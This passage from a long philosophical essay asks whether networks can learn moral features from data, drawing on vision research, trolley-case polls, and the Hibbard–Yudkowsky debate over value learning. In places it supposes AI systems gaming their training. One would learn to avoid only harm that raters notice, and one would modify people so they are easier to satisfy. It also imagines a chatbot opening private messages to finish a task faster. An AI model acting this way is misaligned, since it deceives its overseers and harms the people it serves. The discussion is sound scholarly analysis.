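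Most of these eight-way labels came from networks that had already been trained, in the main case on captioned pictures, so the labels may have passed on some human knowledge. Mehta and Bonner therefore also built eight categories by hand, combining three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor). These did slightly worse but still beat the 1,000 categories on the odd-one-out judgments. Categories based on raw pixel values did worse than no training at all, so a few broad distinctions are enough only if they are the right kind. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that telling many similar things apart must require further learning.

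Training made little difference to how closely networks matched the brain regions that handle the earliest stages of vision, and an untrained network was the best match for one such region in macaques. The structure of a convolutional network therefore accounts for some of the resemblance before any learning.

Networks with different designs and training might learn different features. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 networks, including label-trained and self-supervised ones. They reduced each network's measures of similarity among 22,248 pictures to 50 dimensions, then measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other networks. Finding such dimensions doesn't require human raters, but Mahner and colleagues asked online participants what the pictures that scored highest on a dimension had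 in common.

Participants found no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared ones. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% reflected a type of object or concept, such as animals or food, sometimes together with a similar appearance.

No single factor, whether design, training task, training data or size, explained which dimensions recurred across networks. Networks with more of the shared dimensions better predicted human similarity judgments and the activity of cells in a macaque's visual cortex. But dimensions unique to one network had just as much effect as the shared ones on which pictures that network represented as similar, and people mostly could not say what those unique dimensions were.

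## The argument from vision to ethics

Vision researchers did better once they stopped specifying features and let networks learn them. Some philosophers think the same could happen in ethics. Their reasons, put together, make this argument:

1. Vision networks learned the features they needed from examples, although nobody had specified those features.
2. Moral competence is more like a perceptual skill than like deduction from rules.
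3. The data that a network can train on contain the structure that moral judgment responds to.
4. So a network can learn morally relevant features too, without anyone listing them.

This is an argument from analogy, so its conclusion could be false even if its premises are true. The evidence about vision is strong, and Railton lists the control of movement among other tasks that machines have learned well. The premises about moral competence and the data are more controversial. Philosophers were defending versions of both more than a decade before the 2012 ImageNet result.

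### Moral knowledge as connection strengths

In *Rules*, Paul Churchland rejects a textbook's definition of morality as a set of fundamental rules that guide people's actions. He points out that chimpanzees cannot state rules, yet an adult chimpanzee will scold a juvenile for stealing an infant's food and give the food back. Churchland's aunt Betty lost all use of language after a stroke, but she remained as trustworthy as before, comforted tearful children and shared out pastries fairly. Rules would also be too slow for many skills. A basketball player who had memorised 10,000 of them could not find the relevant one in time to pass the ball.

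These examples show that people can behave well without consulting rules they could put into words. But Aunt Betty had presumably learned to behave well with the help of language, long before her stroke, so the examples don't show that people can learn this without language. They also don't settle whether her brain was following rules that nobody could state.

Churchland proposes instead that moral knowledge consists of the strengths of the connections between brain cells, which experience adjusts much as training adjusts a network's weights. His advice is "don't think rules". A trained brain compares each new situation with prototypes, which are typical situations built up from past cases. A child who sees Johnny slip a banana out of the lunch bag next to Michael immediately sees a theft. The theft prototype leads the child to expect, for example, that the banana is Michael's and that there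 will be a row when he finds out.

To show that a brain has room for enough prototypes, Churchland describes a small network in which 327,680 connections sort pictures of faces into five emotions. At the same ratio, the number of categories that a brain with 100 trillion connections could learn is

(5 / 327,680) × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.5 billion

He treats this as a theoretical upper limit. The estimate is very rough, since categories can share connections and some need more than others, but a brain probably has enough capacity to do without rules.

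Churchland thinks moral arguments fit this account too. In disputes about abortion, each side begins with a rule, either about the right to life or about a woman's right to control her own body. Both sides soon turn to which prototype an early fetus resembles more, a person or a cluster of cells.

William Casebeer (2001), in *Natural Ethical Facts*, a dissertation that Churchland supervised, describes morality as "knowing how" more than "knowing that". He pictures acts as points in a moral state-space, with similar acts close together, and expects people to disagree most about acts near a boundary between regions. He draws such a space only as an illustration, without data, but suggests that researchers could train a network on the answers of highly developed moral reasoners and see whether the main directions in its space match any moral theory. Guarini's analysis of the Moral Case Classifier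 was a step towards this.

Casebeer thinks moral perception works like other perception. A line drawing of a cube can seem to face either of two ways, and in 1986 researchers described a network that shifted between the two readings before settling on one. Similarly, someone may see a blunt remark first as honest and then as cruel. Moral argument may work partly by drawing attention to features that cause such a change. When Casebeer was writing, networks could recognise faces, steer cars and sort good apples from bad, but he noted that hardly anyone had used them to model moral thinking, so his case relied on the analogy with perception.

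Matthew Brown's *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, a 2026 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, applies Churchland's account to language models. Their design is newer than that of the networks Churchland discussed, but Brown thinks they still encode similarities and differences as positions in a high-dimensional space. The larger change is in the input. Churchland usually discussed networks that took in images or sounds, whereas a language model takes in text, so its information about the world is second-hand.

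### Learning ethics by predicting people

Railton applies the argument to machines. Systems that learn to predict text acquire much of the structure of a language without a built-in grammar, and he asks whether the same kind of learning could find moral structure in human interaction. A machine might watch people for many hours and predict what they will do in the next second, then in the next minute. To predict well, it would need to represent what people want, believe and intend. Intentions also matter morally, because they distinguish an accident from an attack. A machine could therefore learn to detect some morally relevant features because detecting them improves its predictions.

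This proposal assumes that moral judgment uses general abilities rather than a special moral faculty. Railton cites reviews of brain-imaging studies, which found that moral judgment relies heavily on the default network, a set of brain regions also involved in remembering, imagining possible futures and working out what others are thinking. He warns that it is too early for a definitive picture. Even a confirmed overlap would not show that learning alone is enough for moral judgment, because those regions may have evolved to support it along with their other functions.

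### Five trolley cases

Railton's most detailed illustration comes from his lectures at the University of Michigan. Over several years, he asked undergraduates about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone acts, and they answered confidentially on wireless keypads. He also asked how their trust in a roommate would change if they learned the roommate had acted this way.

| Case | What the agent does | Students' verdict | Effect on trust |
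|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Diverts the trolley onto a sidetrack, where it kills one worker | About 80% say to do it | Mostly no change |
| Loop | Diverts it onto a track that leads back to the five, but a large worker's body stops it | About 80% say to do it | Mostly no change |
| Wave | Waves the five off the track, but another man follows the same signal, steps onto the track and dies | 70–90% say to do it | Mostly no change |
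| Footbridge | Pushes a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley | About 75% say not to | 70–80% would trust the roommate less |
| Beckon | Beckons to a large man, who steps onto the track and stops the trolley with his body | 60–70% say not to | Much the same as Footbridge |

Philosophers and psychologists had already proposed several features to explain why people approve of pulling the switch but not of pushing the man. One proposal was that pushing uses the man as a means, whereas the death in Switch is a side effect. But in Loop a man's body also stops the trolley, and most students approve. Another was that people recoil from killing someone at close range with their own muscles. But in Beckon the agent only gestures from a distance, and most students still disapprove. A gesture also lures someone to his death in Wave, so luring can't explain the disapproval either.

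The answers about trust divide the five cases the same way as the verdicts, and so do the feelings students expected to have if they visited the dead person's family. After acting in Switch, Loop or Wave, they mostly expected to feel regret and guilt, and thought the family might understand. After acting in Footbridge or Beckon, they expected to feel regret and shame, and expected little or no understanding from the family.

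Railton suggests that students imagine what kind of person would do such a thing, drawing on their general knowledge of people. None of the competing explanations included what an act shows about the agent among their features, and the students could respond to this feature without being able to name it. If Railton is right, a designer who had programmed in the number of deaths, the use of someone as a means and the use of physical force would have left out the feature that best sorts the cases. A network trained on enough human behaviour might have learned it.

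The polls were informal, which Railton acknowledges by calling them "suggestive only", and they don't show which judgment came first. A student who has already decided that pushing the man is wrong may trust the roommate less for that reason, and about as many students would trust the roommate less as thought pushing was wrong. But the trust answers don't simply repeat the verdicts, since between 25% and 30% of students thought one should push the man and only about 5% would trust a roommate more for doing it.

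The older explanation, which distinguishes means from side effects, is also stronger than Railton suggests. It sorts four of the five cases correctly, since a man's body stops the trolley in Footbridge and Beckon but not in Switch or Wave. Only Loop counts against it, and Railton notes that the order in which people hear the cases may influence their verdicts on Loop.

A poll about driverless cars gives Railton's explanation some separate support. Between 70% and 80% of students consistently approved of programming a car to swerve away from five people in a crosswalk, even if it killed one person on a walkway. At first only 35% approved of programming it to swerve into a wall and kill its passenger, but this rose to 65% over several years. The difference between the two policies also disappeared over a term of discussion, while the differences between the trolley cases persisted. Railton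 attributes this to people coming to see the car as following a general policy, which left no agent whose character they could judge. Alternatively, students may have gradually stopped imagining themselves as the passenger.

Even if people respond to what an act shows about the agent, this may not justify their verdicts. An act can be right even if most people who would do it are callous. Railton cites studies in which people who would push the man scored higher on average for psychopathy and lower for altruism, so distrusting them may be reasonable. But he also cites later work that qualifies this finding. A network that learned what an act shows about the agent would predict verdicts better, whether or not it had learned what makes pushing the man wrong.

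### Whether moral competence is like perception

People notice the mistake in "the cats is hungry" at once, without deducing it from a rule, yet it is a mistake because it breaks a rule of grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this as an objection to treating moral perception as evidence against principles, since a skill can feel like perception and still have rules behind it. The objection weakens Churchland's case against rules, but it supports the argument that machines can acquire moral judgment without an explicit account of moral features. Language models learned grammar from text without anyone giving them its rules. If morality also has hidden rules, a network might learn them the same way.

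Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, argues that no finite set of rules could pick out everything people notice as morally important. Wearing yellow shoelaces normally has no moral importance, but it does if you have promised your girlfriend to wear them on a date. One could object that only the promise matters, and that a single rule about promises covers shoelaces of every colour. Tsu replies that taking a promise seriously requires caring about what was promised. Both sides can therefore agree that a competent judge has to connect a general concern with details that no list mentions. A machine that learns from whole descriptions at least has a chance to do this.

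Other philosophers accept Churchland's account of the brain but think he underrates rules. *Making Moral Space*, Andy Clark's reply to him, says their disagreement partly concerns the role of moral talk. Tsu describes an example of Clark's in which Muslim parents want a school to excuse their daughter from activities that involve physical closeness to boys, while the head teacher wants to let the girl decide. Clark thinks they can make progress only if each side states the principles behind its view. Tsu replies that the parents might tell a story from scripture instead. Either way, they need to say what they think is important, and a machine that could only recognise wrong acts could contribute nothing to such a conversation.

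Perception also seems the wrong model for decisions about the future. Maya has to decide whether to open Tom's letter before she opens it, so there is no act for her to see. No one has seen most of philosophers' trolley cases either. The best reply is that people judge such cases by imagining them. Railton thinks that his students imagined the possible actions and other people's reactions. Casebeer likewise describes moral deliberation as a rehearsal, and notes that visual imagination uses some of the same parts of the brain as sight. This is hardly a problem for a system that works from descriptions, because a description of an imagined case has the same form as a description of a real one.

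Paul Thagard, whom Casebeer discusses, objects that accounts of ethics as perception neglect deduction and deliberation. Thagard simulated deliberation about capital punishment with a network that searches for the most coherent set of beliefs. Coherence depends on how well principles fit judgments, how well both fit factual hypotheses, whether the judgments serve people's goals, and whether they match judgments about similar cases. The simulation shows that a network can do more than recognise patterns. But it doesn't show that a network can learn what matters, because the network started from principles, judgments and beliefs it had not learned.

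Moral judgments also need grounds in a way that some perceptual judgments do not. If an act is wrong, something else about it makes it wrong, such as the absence of consent. The philosopher Robert Audi, whom Tsu cites, proposes that people perceive wrongness indirectly, by perceiving the facts that make an act wrong. A layered network could work similarly, as InceptionV1 does when it detects a car from its wheels and windows. But the network's input would have to include the facts that make the act wrong.

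### Whether the data contain what matters

A clear photograph of a zebra shows the stripes that identify it, but wrongness, as Tsu points out, has no colour, smell or weight, and the facts that make an act wrong may not be visible either. Churchland admits that the child in his example could be mistaken. Perhaps Michael had stolen the banana earlier and Johnny was taking it back. The scene would look the same, but Johnny would be the victim. If nine out of ten scenes that look like this are thefts, a system that receives only the scene cannot be expected to classify more than 90% of them correctly, however many examples it trains on.

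The best reply to this objection is that a person who saw only the same recording would make the same mistakes. On Churchland's account, the brain tries the most likely interpretation first and revises it if later evidence doesn't fit. A machine could do the same if it received a longer recording, or an account of what had happened before lunch. It may have learned what theft is and still lack the evidence to tell whether this banana was stolen. Consequences are a similar problem, since nobody can observe them before acting, and people have to estimate them too.

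The reply is weaker if the information is also missing from the training data. A network trained only on short silent recordings of lunchtimes may never get any sign of who owned what, and then it cannot learn that ownership matters. Text is a better source of this information, because people write down what they intended, what belonged to whom and what happened the day before. But, as Brown points out, a learner trained on text gets everything through other people's descriptions.

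Current systems seem to draw their moral distinctions mainly from text. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models that accept both text and pictures, in which only one feature of a dilemma changed at a time. The models clearly favoured saving humans over non-humans and children over adults when the dilemma was in words, but these preferences almost disappeared when it was in a picture. The models also became more permissive, apparently because they were less sensitive to whether the harm was intentional. One of them, LLaMA-3.2-90B, dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who takes the comparison with vision literally, because the models could make these distinctions in text but mostly failed to apply them to pictures.

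### Whether anything can check the labels

If two people disagree about whether a photograph shows a zebra, they can go and look at the animal, but they have no instrument for checking whether Maya acted wrongly. Researchers can ask more people or more thoughtful people, but they are still comparing one moral judgment with another, so an error that everyone shares will stay in the labels.

Churchland replies by comparing ethics with science, in which people also started with poor theories and improved them through long and often painful experience. A society that lives by a bad moral idea may eventually find out what is wrong with it. Casebeer goes further and reduces moral claims to claims about how human beings function, in the biological sense. On that theory, evidence about what helps people to flourish can count for or against a moral label, much as evidence about an animal can count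 for or against the animal's label. This answers the objection most directly, but it depends on a theory of ethics that many philosophers reject.

A machine could also learn from how people respond to it. Railton imagines machines as apprentices and partners that learn, by working with people, what makes cooperation succeed. People who refuse to cooperate or complain of unfair treatment provide information that fixed labels do not. However, cooperation can run smoothly on unjust terms, as it might in a community where wives have stopped objecting to husbands who open their letters.

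Feedback may also teach something other than what the teacher intends. Casebeer, who had taught at the US Air Force Academy, discusses its honour code, which forbids cadets to lie, steal or cheat. Strict enforcement might teach them not to do these things, or only to avoid appearing to do them. He believes that the cadets learn honesty, but their disciplinary records could not show this, because a careful liar would have the same record as an honest cadet.

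## Why the same examples fit different moral concepts

The Air Force cadets' disciplinary records fit both "Don't lie" and "Don't get caught lying". Any set of examples that leaves some cases out fits more than one rule. If the set is small, one can count the rules that fit.

If each of the five boxes on the form about Tom's letter contains only "yes" or "no", there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to fill in the form. A rule is any assignment of "wrong" or "permissible" to all 32 cases, so there are 2³² rules, about 4.3 billion. If ethicists label 20 of the cases, the rules that fit those labels can still give either verdict on each of the other 12, so 2¹² = 4,096 rules remain. For any one of those 12 cases, half of the remaining rules give "wrong" and half give "permissible", so the labels alone provide no information about unlabelled cases.

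The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about scientific evidence in the 1950s. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. If that date is the start of 2031, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims differ about emeralds first dug up in 2031. One could likewise call an act "grong" if it is wrong and happens before 2031, or is permissible and happens later. Every past act correctly labelled "wrong" is also grong.

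Whether a concept counts as simple depends on the concepts one starts with. English speakers can define "green" without mentioning a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green".

A learner has to favour some of the rules that fit its examples over others, a preference called its inductive bias. Suppose a learner considers only rules that depend on a single box, such as "wrong if the owner did not agree" or "wrong if the envelope was sealed". These two rules disagree about 16 of the 32 cases. Only 12 cases have no label, so at least four of those 16 are labelled, and the two rules cannot both fit them. The same is true of any two single-box rules, so at most one can fit all 20 labels.

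The bias can also lead to the wrong rule. Suppose reading the letter is wrong only if the owner did not agree and nobody is in danger. This rule differs from the simple consent rule in the eight cases where someone is in danger and the owner did not agree. If nobody has labelled any of those eight, both rules fit every label, and a learner that prefers fewer boxes will choose the consent rule. It will then output "wrong" when Maya opens the letter to find out where Tom has gone.

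A neural network's inductive bias comes from its structure, starting weights and training method. This bias makes the network more likely to learn some of the 4,096 rules than others, so the number of rules doesn't show that it will probably learn the wrong one. But if it learns the right one, the labels alone can't explain why.

### Shape and texture

Cats in photographs nearly always have both the shape and the fur of a cat, so the label "cat" fits either property. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They compared people's answers with those of four networks trained on ImageNet. The table includes only answers that matched the shape or the texture.

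| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the design in which Olah and colleagues found units that detect cars from their wheels and windows. Networks of this design can detect how an object's parts are arranged and still mostly follow texture when arrangement and texture conflict.

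The networks were not exactly mistaken, since the researchers told participants that there was no right answer. Texture had also predicted the labels well in training. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels included the correct label among its five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues then gave each ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The patch network reached only 10.0% on these pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose shape over texture in 81% of conflicts, although its design and the labels had not changed.

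Changing how a network trains can have a similar effect. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) began training with blurred, faint pictures and gradually made them clearer, imitating how human sight develops from birth to age 25. On 1.5 million photographs, this raised ResNet-50's preference for shape from 34% to 90% but reduced its accuracy somewhat. A milder version raised the preference to 70% and made the network slightly more accurate. Lu and colleagues report that most networks have a shape preference between 20% and 40%, whatever their design or the size of their training set.

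Some newer models rely more on shape. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that their network came closer than any earlier one to the human balance of shape and texture. According to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), one model that answers questions about pictures chose the shape 68% of the time, but GPT-4V had one of the lowest shape scores in the study. Models with larger language components did not reliably prefer shape more. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks still mostly followed texture, while those trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape.

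Researchers also disagree about the test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that many of the pictures are hard to recognise, such as a keyboard almost hidden by elephant skin. The score is also a ratio, so a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same 80% as one that recognises 80% and 20%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on painted styles did, so a higher score may not mean that a network is better at processing shape.

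Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour separately instead of making them conflict. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape (small details of form) and that newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance. It is therefore unclear how much these networks rely on texture itself. But on any of these accounts, a network can learn people's labels for ordinary photographs without using the overall shapes that people rely on.

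### A moral shortcut

The same thing could happen with moral cases. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 short stories, half of which involve harm. The writers have described every harmful act in violent language, with verbs such as "smashed" and "slashed", and every harmless act calmly. Let *H* be 1 if a story contains harm and *V* be 1 if its wording is violent, with each 0 otherwise. The network calculates

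*s* = *aH* + *bV*

and training pushes *s* towards 1 for wrong acts and 0 for permissible ones. *H* and *V* are equal in every story, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the network responds only to harm. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, it responds only to wording. Both versions would get a perfect score on held-out stories by the same writers.

A reader can see violent words directly but has to infer whether anyone came to harm. The network's earlier layers might therefore produce a stronger signal for wording than for harm, say 2 instead of 1. If both weights start at zero, each training step changes *b* twice as much as *a*, because the change is proportional to the input. Training settles when *a* + 2*b* = 1, which gives *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4. Harm then adds 0.2 to a story's score, and violent wording adds 0.8.

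Suppose the network outputs "wrong" when a story's score is above 0.5 and "permissible" otherwise. It has learned something about harm, but not enough to classify these two stories correctly. A story in which a nurse quietly replaces a patient's medicine with water, and he dies in his sleep, scores 0.2, so the network outputs "permissible". A story in which a comedian "slaughtered" a delighted audience scores 0.8, so it outputs "wrong".

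### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

The same problem was central to an argument about machines more intelligent than people. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected Asimov's laws of robotics because laws are ambiguous and take judgment to apply. He proposed that simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, without anyone having to list what makes people happy. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful ones as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour produced it.

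Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected in 2006 that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. He developed the objection in *Magical Categories* (2008), starting with a story that he says may not be true. In the story, researchers trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks for the US Army, using 100 photographs, half with tanks and half without. The network then classified another 100 correctly, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

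Yudkowsky imagines training data in which the positive examples are human smiles and the negative ones are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. "Human smile" fits these data, and so does a category that also includes microscopic smiley faces. The machine learns whichever category its inductive bias favors, which may not be the correct one, since that depends on what people want. The designers would be unlikely to include a microscopic smiley face among the negative examples because they wouldn't think to exclude one.

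In another of his examples, a machine trained on photographs of living and dead people in ancient Greece would not learn whether it is murder to switch off life support for someone with severe brain damage. Nobody then was on life support, so the considerations that matter now had no influence on the labels. The argument is convincing for photographs, but Greek writing about what makes life worth living might contain some of those considerations. The example therefore shows the need for richer data more clearly than it shows a limit on learning.

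In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), a message to several mailing lists, Hibbard answered the original objection by arguing that anyone who could build a superintelligent machine could also build one that recognised human expressions better than people do and would not mistake smiley faces for human ones. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they describe a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. He had also revised his proposal so that the machine would keep learning to recognise happiness, guided by whether people agreed with its judgments.

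Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that a tank detector the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake, because it would have been trained on the same photographs. He later added that a machine can tell two pictures apart by any difference between them, but to classify them it needs a way to decide which differences matter. A superintelligent machine could easily tell a smiley face from a human smile and still put both in the category it had learned to value.

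Hibbard replied that people broadly agree about what is human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if training rewarded it for agreeing with them. A capable learner could indeed predict that people would reject the smiley faces, but the reply relies on the machine having learned the right concept of agreement. Yudkowsky had already suggested that a machine might instead value tiny loudspeakers that repeat "Yes! Good job!"

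In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) gave up the proposal for a different reason. A machine that valued people's satisfaction would modify them to make them easier to satisfy. Yudkowsky had described a similar failure in 2008, in which a machine learns exactly which expressions people count as smiles and then wires their faces into permanent smiles. In both cases the machine classifies correctly but has learned to recognise only part of what people care about.

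### What language models changed

Large language models revived the dispute. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. MIRI's researchers had often said it would be hard to specify a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett argued that GPT-4 was on its way to being such a function, roughly as reliable as an ordinary person, since anyone could describe an outcome to it and read its answer. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to be unable to understand them.

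Barnett quotes a passage from MIRI's technical agenda suggesting that machines might learn human values much as they learn to identify cats in pictures. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares of MIRI discusses open problems with learning values from labelled data.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting the right concept into a machine's preferences, and that a complicated concept makes this harder. He later made the same point in a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an earlier essay about a wish that goes wrong because it leaves out most of what the wisher wants.

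*Magical Categories* partly supports Barnett. It describes the real problem as "one of communication", because no training data can fully determine the boundaries of a category such as "good". GPT-4's answers are evidence that ordinary text can determine much more of those boundaries than a set of labelled faces can. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such language ability so early. But the essay is also about what a machine would pursue, which correct answers to questions don't show.

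Current chatbots can explain that a galaxy full of microscopic smiley faces would make nobody happy. By itself, this is weak evidence that they have learned the concept of happiness, since people have discussed the example online for two decades and their discussions are probably in the training text. Sensible answers about situations that nobody has discussed are better evidence.

One commenter compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers. That instruction is also short, but nobody thinks it would make a powerful machine safe. Another commenter replied that a person on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system making the decision. This answers the practical objection, but the rest of the system would still have to act on the model's answer.

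### Knowing a concept and acting on it

In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard argues that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser largely agrees, but replies that a machine could learn those values without being motivated by them. An embezzler, for example, may understand what theft is and still steal. Here, a system knows a concept if it can sort cases by it, and is guided by the concept if its behavior depends on it.

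*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) makes a related distinction between how much information about shape a vision network represents and how much that information contributes to its classifications. A system that acts can also behave in ways that conflict with its verdicts, and testing only the verdicts would not reveal this. For example, a chatbot might answer that Maya should not open Tom's letter, then open Tom's private messages while doing a job for her because that is the quickest way to finish.

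Learning to predict text corrects many mistakes about what harm is, because a system that misunderstands harm makes worse predictions. It does not directly correct a system that understands harm but does nothing to avoid it. Developers can add training that rewards harmless behaviour, but, as with the cadets, every rewarded action may fit both "Avoid harm" and "Avoid harm that the raters will notice".

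People who commented on Barnett's post disagreed about whether current models care about human preferences or only predict them. One asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 only predicts these preferences and does not share them. Vojta Kovarik thought that current language models do care about people's preferences, and that the difficulty is making more powerful systems care robustly, so that their concern generalises correctly, holds up when they pursue goals much harder, and does not compete with other aims. Kovarik's version of the problem is easier to investigate, because researchers can test whether a model's behaviour changes under new conditions without first deciding what it means for a machine to care.

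### What narrows the choice

More examples of the same kind would not help the network that learned from violent stories, because harm and wording would still go together in every one. But if the writers added calm stories of harm with the label "wrong", only *a* = 1 would fit those stories, and *b* would then have to be 0 to fit the old ones. Geirhos and colleagues did something similar with pictures by replacing the textures. Contrasting cases like these remove a shortcut efficiently, but someone usually has to suspect the shortcut first.

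Broad pretraining can help with shortcuts that nobody suspects. Novels, court reports and sports pages include calm descriptions of poisoning and violent descriptions of football, and a network trained on them would predict such text better if it represented harm separately from wording. Suppose it then starts on the 1,000 stories with a signal of 2 for harm and 1 for wording. Harm now adds 0.8 to the score and wording 0.2, the reverse of the earlier result, so the network gets both the nurse and the comedian right with the same labels as before. The evidence from vision is mixed. Guidance from language moved some networks towards shape, but GPT-4V's broad training did not give it a strong preference for shape.

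Researchers can find out which rule a system has learned by testing it on altered cases. They could write each story in four versions, with and without harm, in calm and violent language. They should report accuracy for each version separately, because a single ratio could hide poor performance on all four, as Kim and colleagues found with pictures. The test still covers only the details that researchers think to vary.

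The number of rival rules researchers need to exclude depends partly on where people will use the system. A system that sorts complaints about opened letters will meet a fairly narrow range of cases, so a slightly odd concept of privacy may never cause an error. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with much more powerful systems, whose strange motives might lead to catastrophe in unfamiliar conditions. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that this concern has "real force" but treats it as less worrying than they do.

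## What supervision contributes to moral learning

Twenty verdicts on the five-box form leave 4,096 rules that fit. If a teacher truthfully added that the verdict depends only on whether Tom consents and whether he may be in danger, at most two rules would be left. Consent and danger combine in four ways, each covering eight of the 32 cases. Only 12 cases have no label, so at most one combination can be entirely unlabelled, and only its verdict would remain open. Forms of supervision differ in how far they narrow the set of possible rules and in how much the learner must already know to use them.

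### Five ways to teach one case

Suppose Tom has been missing for two days, and Maya asks a chatbot whether she may open his letter. The developers want it to answer that she may, to find out where he went, but should read no more than she needs.

Annotators could start with a verdict label, such as "permissible" for a case about whether Maya may open a letter. Each new label on the form halves the number of rules that fit. This one covers only whether she may open the letter, not when she should stop reading.

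A comparison ranks two answers. One answer might be that Maya can go ahead because Tom will never find out, and the other that nobody may ever open another person's post. A rater has to choose between them, although both are bad. Developers often turn such choices into scores with the formula

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of the two answers. If 75% of raters prefer A, its score is about 1.1 higher. Adding 10 to both scores would fit the choices equally well, so comparisons alone don't settle which answers are good enough. Their advantage is that people can often recognise the better of two answers when they couldn't write a good one.

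A reward is a number that scores a chatbot's own answer, perhaps 0.8 out of 1. Developers can reward answers that nobody anticipated, but the number doesn't show what was wrong with them. The answer might have lost 0.2 for its tone, its length, or something it left out. To find the cause, the training process has to generate other answers and compare their rewards.

To give a correction, the teacher waits for a mistake and then supplies a better answer. If the chatbot told Maya never to open the letter, the teacher could rewrite the answer. The changes would show where the chatbot went wrong, but not the teacher's reason for allowing her to read it, which might be that Tom is missing or that he and Maya are close friends.

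A written principle can include the reason: "Privacy gives people control over who knows about their lives. It yields when someone may need help, but only as far as helping requires." This covers how much Maya should read, and it applies to diaries and phones as well as letters. But the learner must already know what control and help are. A network with random weights could not use the sentence, whereas a language model has been trained on those words in many settings. A mistaken principle is also riskier than a mistaken label, because it can be wrong about thousands of cases instead of one. For example, the remark that only consent and danger matter would again leave out a letter containing a plan to defraud Maya.

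### How much teaching people need

Children judge far more cases than anyone teaches them. John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, concluded that people are born with a system of moral knowledge, which he called universal moral grammar. His argument adapts the poverty of the stimulus argument about language. Children hear a limited sample of sentences and get little explicit instruction, yet they soon understand sentences they have never heard, so they apparently start with some knowledge of grammar. The moral version starts from distinctions people draw but often can't explain, such as the one Cushman, Young and Hauser studied between intended harm and harm foreseen as a side effect. Adults can hardly teach children a distinction they can't put into words, so perhaps children don't learn it.

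Railton doubts that the stimulus is so poor. Infants spend months watching and listening, constantly forming expectations. When an expectation fails, the surprise corrects them without a teacher. By nine months infants can tell what someone is trying to achieve, and by the end of their first year they use the situation to distinguish intentional actions from accidents. Even with an innate grammar, infants would need this kind of learning to pick speech out of other noise and find its recurring units before they could apply the grammar.

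Shaun Nichols and colleagues gave a statistical reply in 2016. Suppose a child hears adults condemn people who caused harm, but never people who merely allowed it. The rule might forbid only causing harm, or it might also forbid allowing it. Assume that the wider rule covers twice as many cases and that the adults' examples are a random sample of violations. The probability that *n* examples in a row all involve causing harm is then 1 under the narrower rule and (1/2)ⁿ under the wider one, which is 1/256 after eight examples. A child who initially considered the two rules equally likely should now favour the narrower one by 256 to 1, although no adult has mentioned the difference between causing and allowing.

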